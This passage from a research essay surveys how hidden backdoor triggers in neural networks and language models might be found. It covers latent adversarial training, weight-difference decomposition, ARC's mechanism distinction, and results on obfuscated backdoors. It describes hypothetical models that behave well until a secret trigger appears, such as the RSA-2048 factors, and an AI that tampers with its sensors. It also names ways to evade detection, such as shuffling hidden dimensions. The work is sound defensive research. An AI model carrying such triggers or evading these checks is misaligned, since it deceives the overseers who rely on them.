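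The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't imply that triggers are easy to find. Kaneko also tested triggers that required k particular strings to appear together. In these tests, the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. For k up to 2, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

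This protection also doesn't cover a single secret password, because a model can memorize it from repeated examples. But there is no evident reason why training would make the model store a hash of the password when storing the password itself would work. The mechanism would probably resemble the unit that counts matching bits, though it might respond to partial matches too weakly for a search to detect.

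More worryingly, a model's general abilities can be enough to implement a one-way trigger, without any cryptography in its weights. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, repeats Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored. A capable model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no search today could find them. The model would need to have adopted this plan, and nothing in the evidence above suggests that ordinary training would lead it to do so.

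### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

If no search can find the secret string, researchers can skip it and switch on the unit directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this approach to remove hidden failures. They divided a network into an early part, f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part, g, which turns the activations into an output. The training objective is

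min over weights of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct output and L is the loss. For each ordinary input, gradient ascent finds the small change δ to the activations that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights to resist it. If f contains the hash check, δ can imitate its result without a matching string.

Casper and colleagues planted triggers in several models and then trained them further on clean data. In an image classifier with triggers made of small patches, perturbing activations improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and trigger removal by 68% more than perturbing pixels did. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural objects, and 1.0% in a text classifier.

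On Llama-2-7B-chat, with the same triggers, perturbing activations worked better than perturbing the input embeddings on one dataset and worse on another. Some settings of both methods strengthened the planted behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of the activation method that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. This gives the search a clearer target, but someone has to specify the behaviour first.

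Perturbing a network's activations may produce a state that no possible input produces. Suppose x is a number between −1 and 1, and one layer computes u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x). At least one of u and v is always zero, so their sum never exceeds 1, and a later unit that computes ReLU(u + v − 1) never fires. A perturbation that sets both u and v to 1 makes it fire. If a decomposition were trained on such states, it could include a part for a computation that the network never performs on any possible input.

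Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every hidden state. To keep perturbations plausible, they limited the perturbed activations to the range found across all neurons in the current batch. This prevents extreme values but still allows combinations that no real input could produce. Limiting each neuron to its own range would be too strict, because a rarely used neuron that stayed at zero throughout the batch could never be switched on.

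If good hash functions exist, no general check can efficiently determine whether any input activates a given unit. Suppose two units each fire when the hash of a 128-bit input matches a stored 256-bit value. One stores the hash of an actual 128-bit string, and the other stores 256 random bits. Almost no 256-bit value is the hash of a 128-bit string, so the second unit will almost certainly never fire on any such input. But no efficient check can distinguish the two stored values, and a perturbation activates both units equally easily.

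### Reading rare structure from the weights

A planted mechanism changes the weights whether or not anyone has an input that uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for these changes by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. For each weight matrix they study, they calculate the difference and split it into simple pieces using singular value decomposition:

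ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The singular value decomposition of ΔW, the weight change from fine-tuning, splits it into pieces of the form σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each piece takes the component of the incoming activations along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. Suppose fine-tuning adds a single piece with σ = 5. On ordinary text where the activations have no component along v, the piece changes nothing, so sampling that text would not reveal it. On a trigger with a component of 1, it moves the output by 5 along u. The decomposition finds u and v without running the model on the ordinary text or the trigger.

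Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices in each layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. They flag a new input if the similarity between its activations and any direction falls outside that direction's range.

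Across 13 backdoored models, the method flagged between 44% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts and at most 1.2% of responses to ordinary prompts. Removing the flagged directions from the activations stopped the attack completely in nine models. An analysis based on activations alone needed many more examples of the trigger. On varied real conversations, it failed to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones even with 100 triggered prompts for every 1,000 ordinary ones.

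This is strong evidence that the weights can reveal mechanisms that typical data miss, but the method detects a trigger only when it appears in an input and doesn't construct one in advance. To audit models without known triggers, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations and read those that produced the most extreme similarities. This is still dataset search, though with better-chosen directions. Activation maximization could also target these directions, without needing a latent from a decomposition trained on typical data.

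The method also needs the base model, so it can't isolate mechanisms learned in pretraining. Applying it to the fine-tuned weights alone, instead of their difference from the base weights, gave perfect detection on some models and nearly random results on others. An attacker could evade the comparison by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, although this would make the difference in weights suspiciously large. A large singular value shows only that fine-tuning changed the weights substantially in the corresponding direction, and there may be no input that uses the change.

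### Telling mechanisms apart when the input arrives

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect an unusual mechanism when the network uses it, so that nobody has to find an input that triggers it beforehand. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI system that predicts which actions will lead to good-looking sensor readings. The readings could look good because things went well or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the predictor uses distinct mechanisms for these two cases, a detector might flag the second without any examples of tampering. ARC plans to define "distinct mechanisms" formally and show that an efficient algorithm can always tell them apart.

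The post's hardest test case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether n is prime by picking a number a and testing whether aⁿ and a have the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a, for a different reason than primes do, which is that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

A stronger test does show that 561 is not prime. The remainder of 2²⁸⁰ divided by 561 is 1, while that of 2¹⁴⁰ is 67. If 561 were prime, the only possible remainders for 2¹⁴⁰ would be 1 and 560. But nobody has an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to this stronger one, and a network might learn the Fermat test without giving anyone a way to find the stronger test. The post's author knows of no clearly distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart, but guesses that there is only about a 20% chance that a suitable general claim that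 they can always be told apart efficiently is true. If it is false, interpretability can't always identify tampering either, because in some cases no efficient method for recognizing it would exist.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a precise version of the problem. An attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and must then alter the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on very few other inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which pair it was given.

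When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect a decision tree of limited size by flagging any input that takes an unusually long path. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and a random input reaches a particular endpoint after k tests with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Changing the output on only a very small fraction of inputs therefore requires an unusually long path. The defender needs no examples of the trigger and evaluates the tree only once.

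Networks may not make their rare paths so visible. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read, which for four yes-or-no inputs is

((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃,

where writing two terms together means "and". This gives the same answer as x₄x₃ except when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. In longer versions, the exception becomes exponentially rare, yet every "and" and "or" in the formula still receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A decomposition that examined these steps separately would find no rarely used part, although the whole formula has a rare behaviour. Rewriting the formula as "x₁x₂x₃ or x₄x₃" exposes the rare part, which suggests that a detector may have to reorganize a network's computation before looking for unusual activity.

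Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation both exist, then no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, and the defender can't recognize the trigger even when given it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction but could plausibly make a network hard to understand in a looser sense. They also point out that their defender sees only the finished function, whereas a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.
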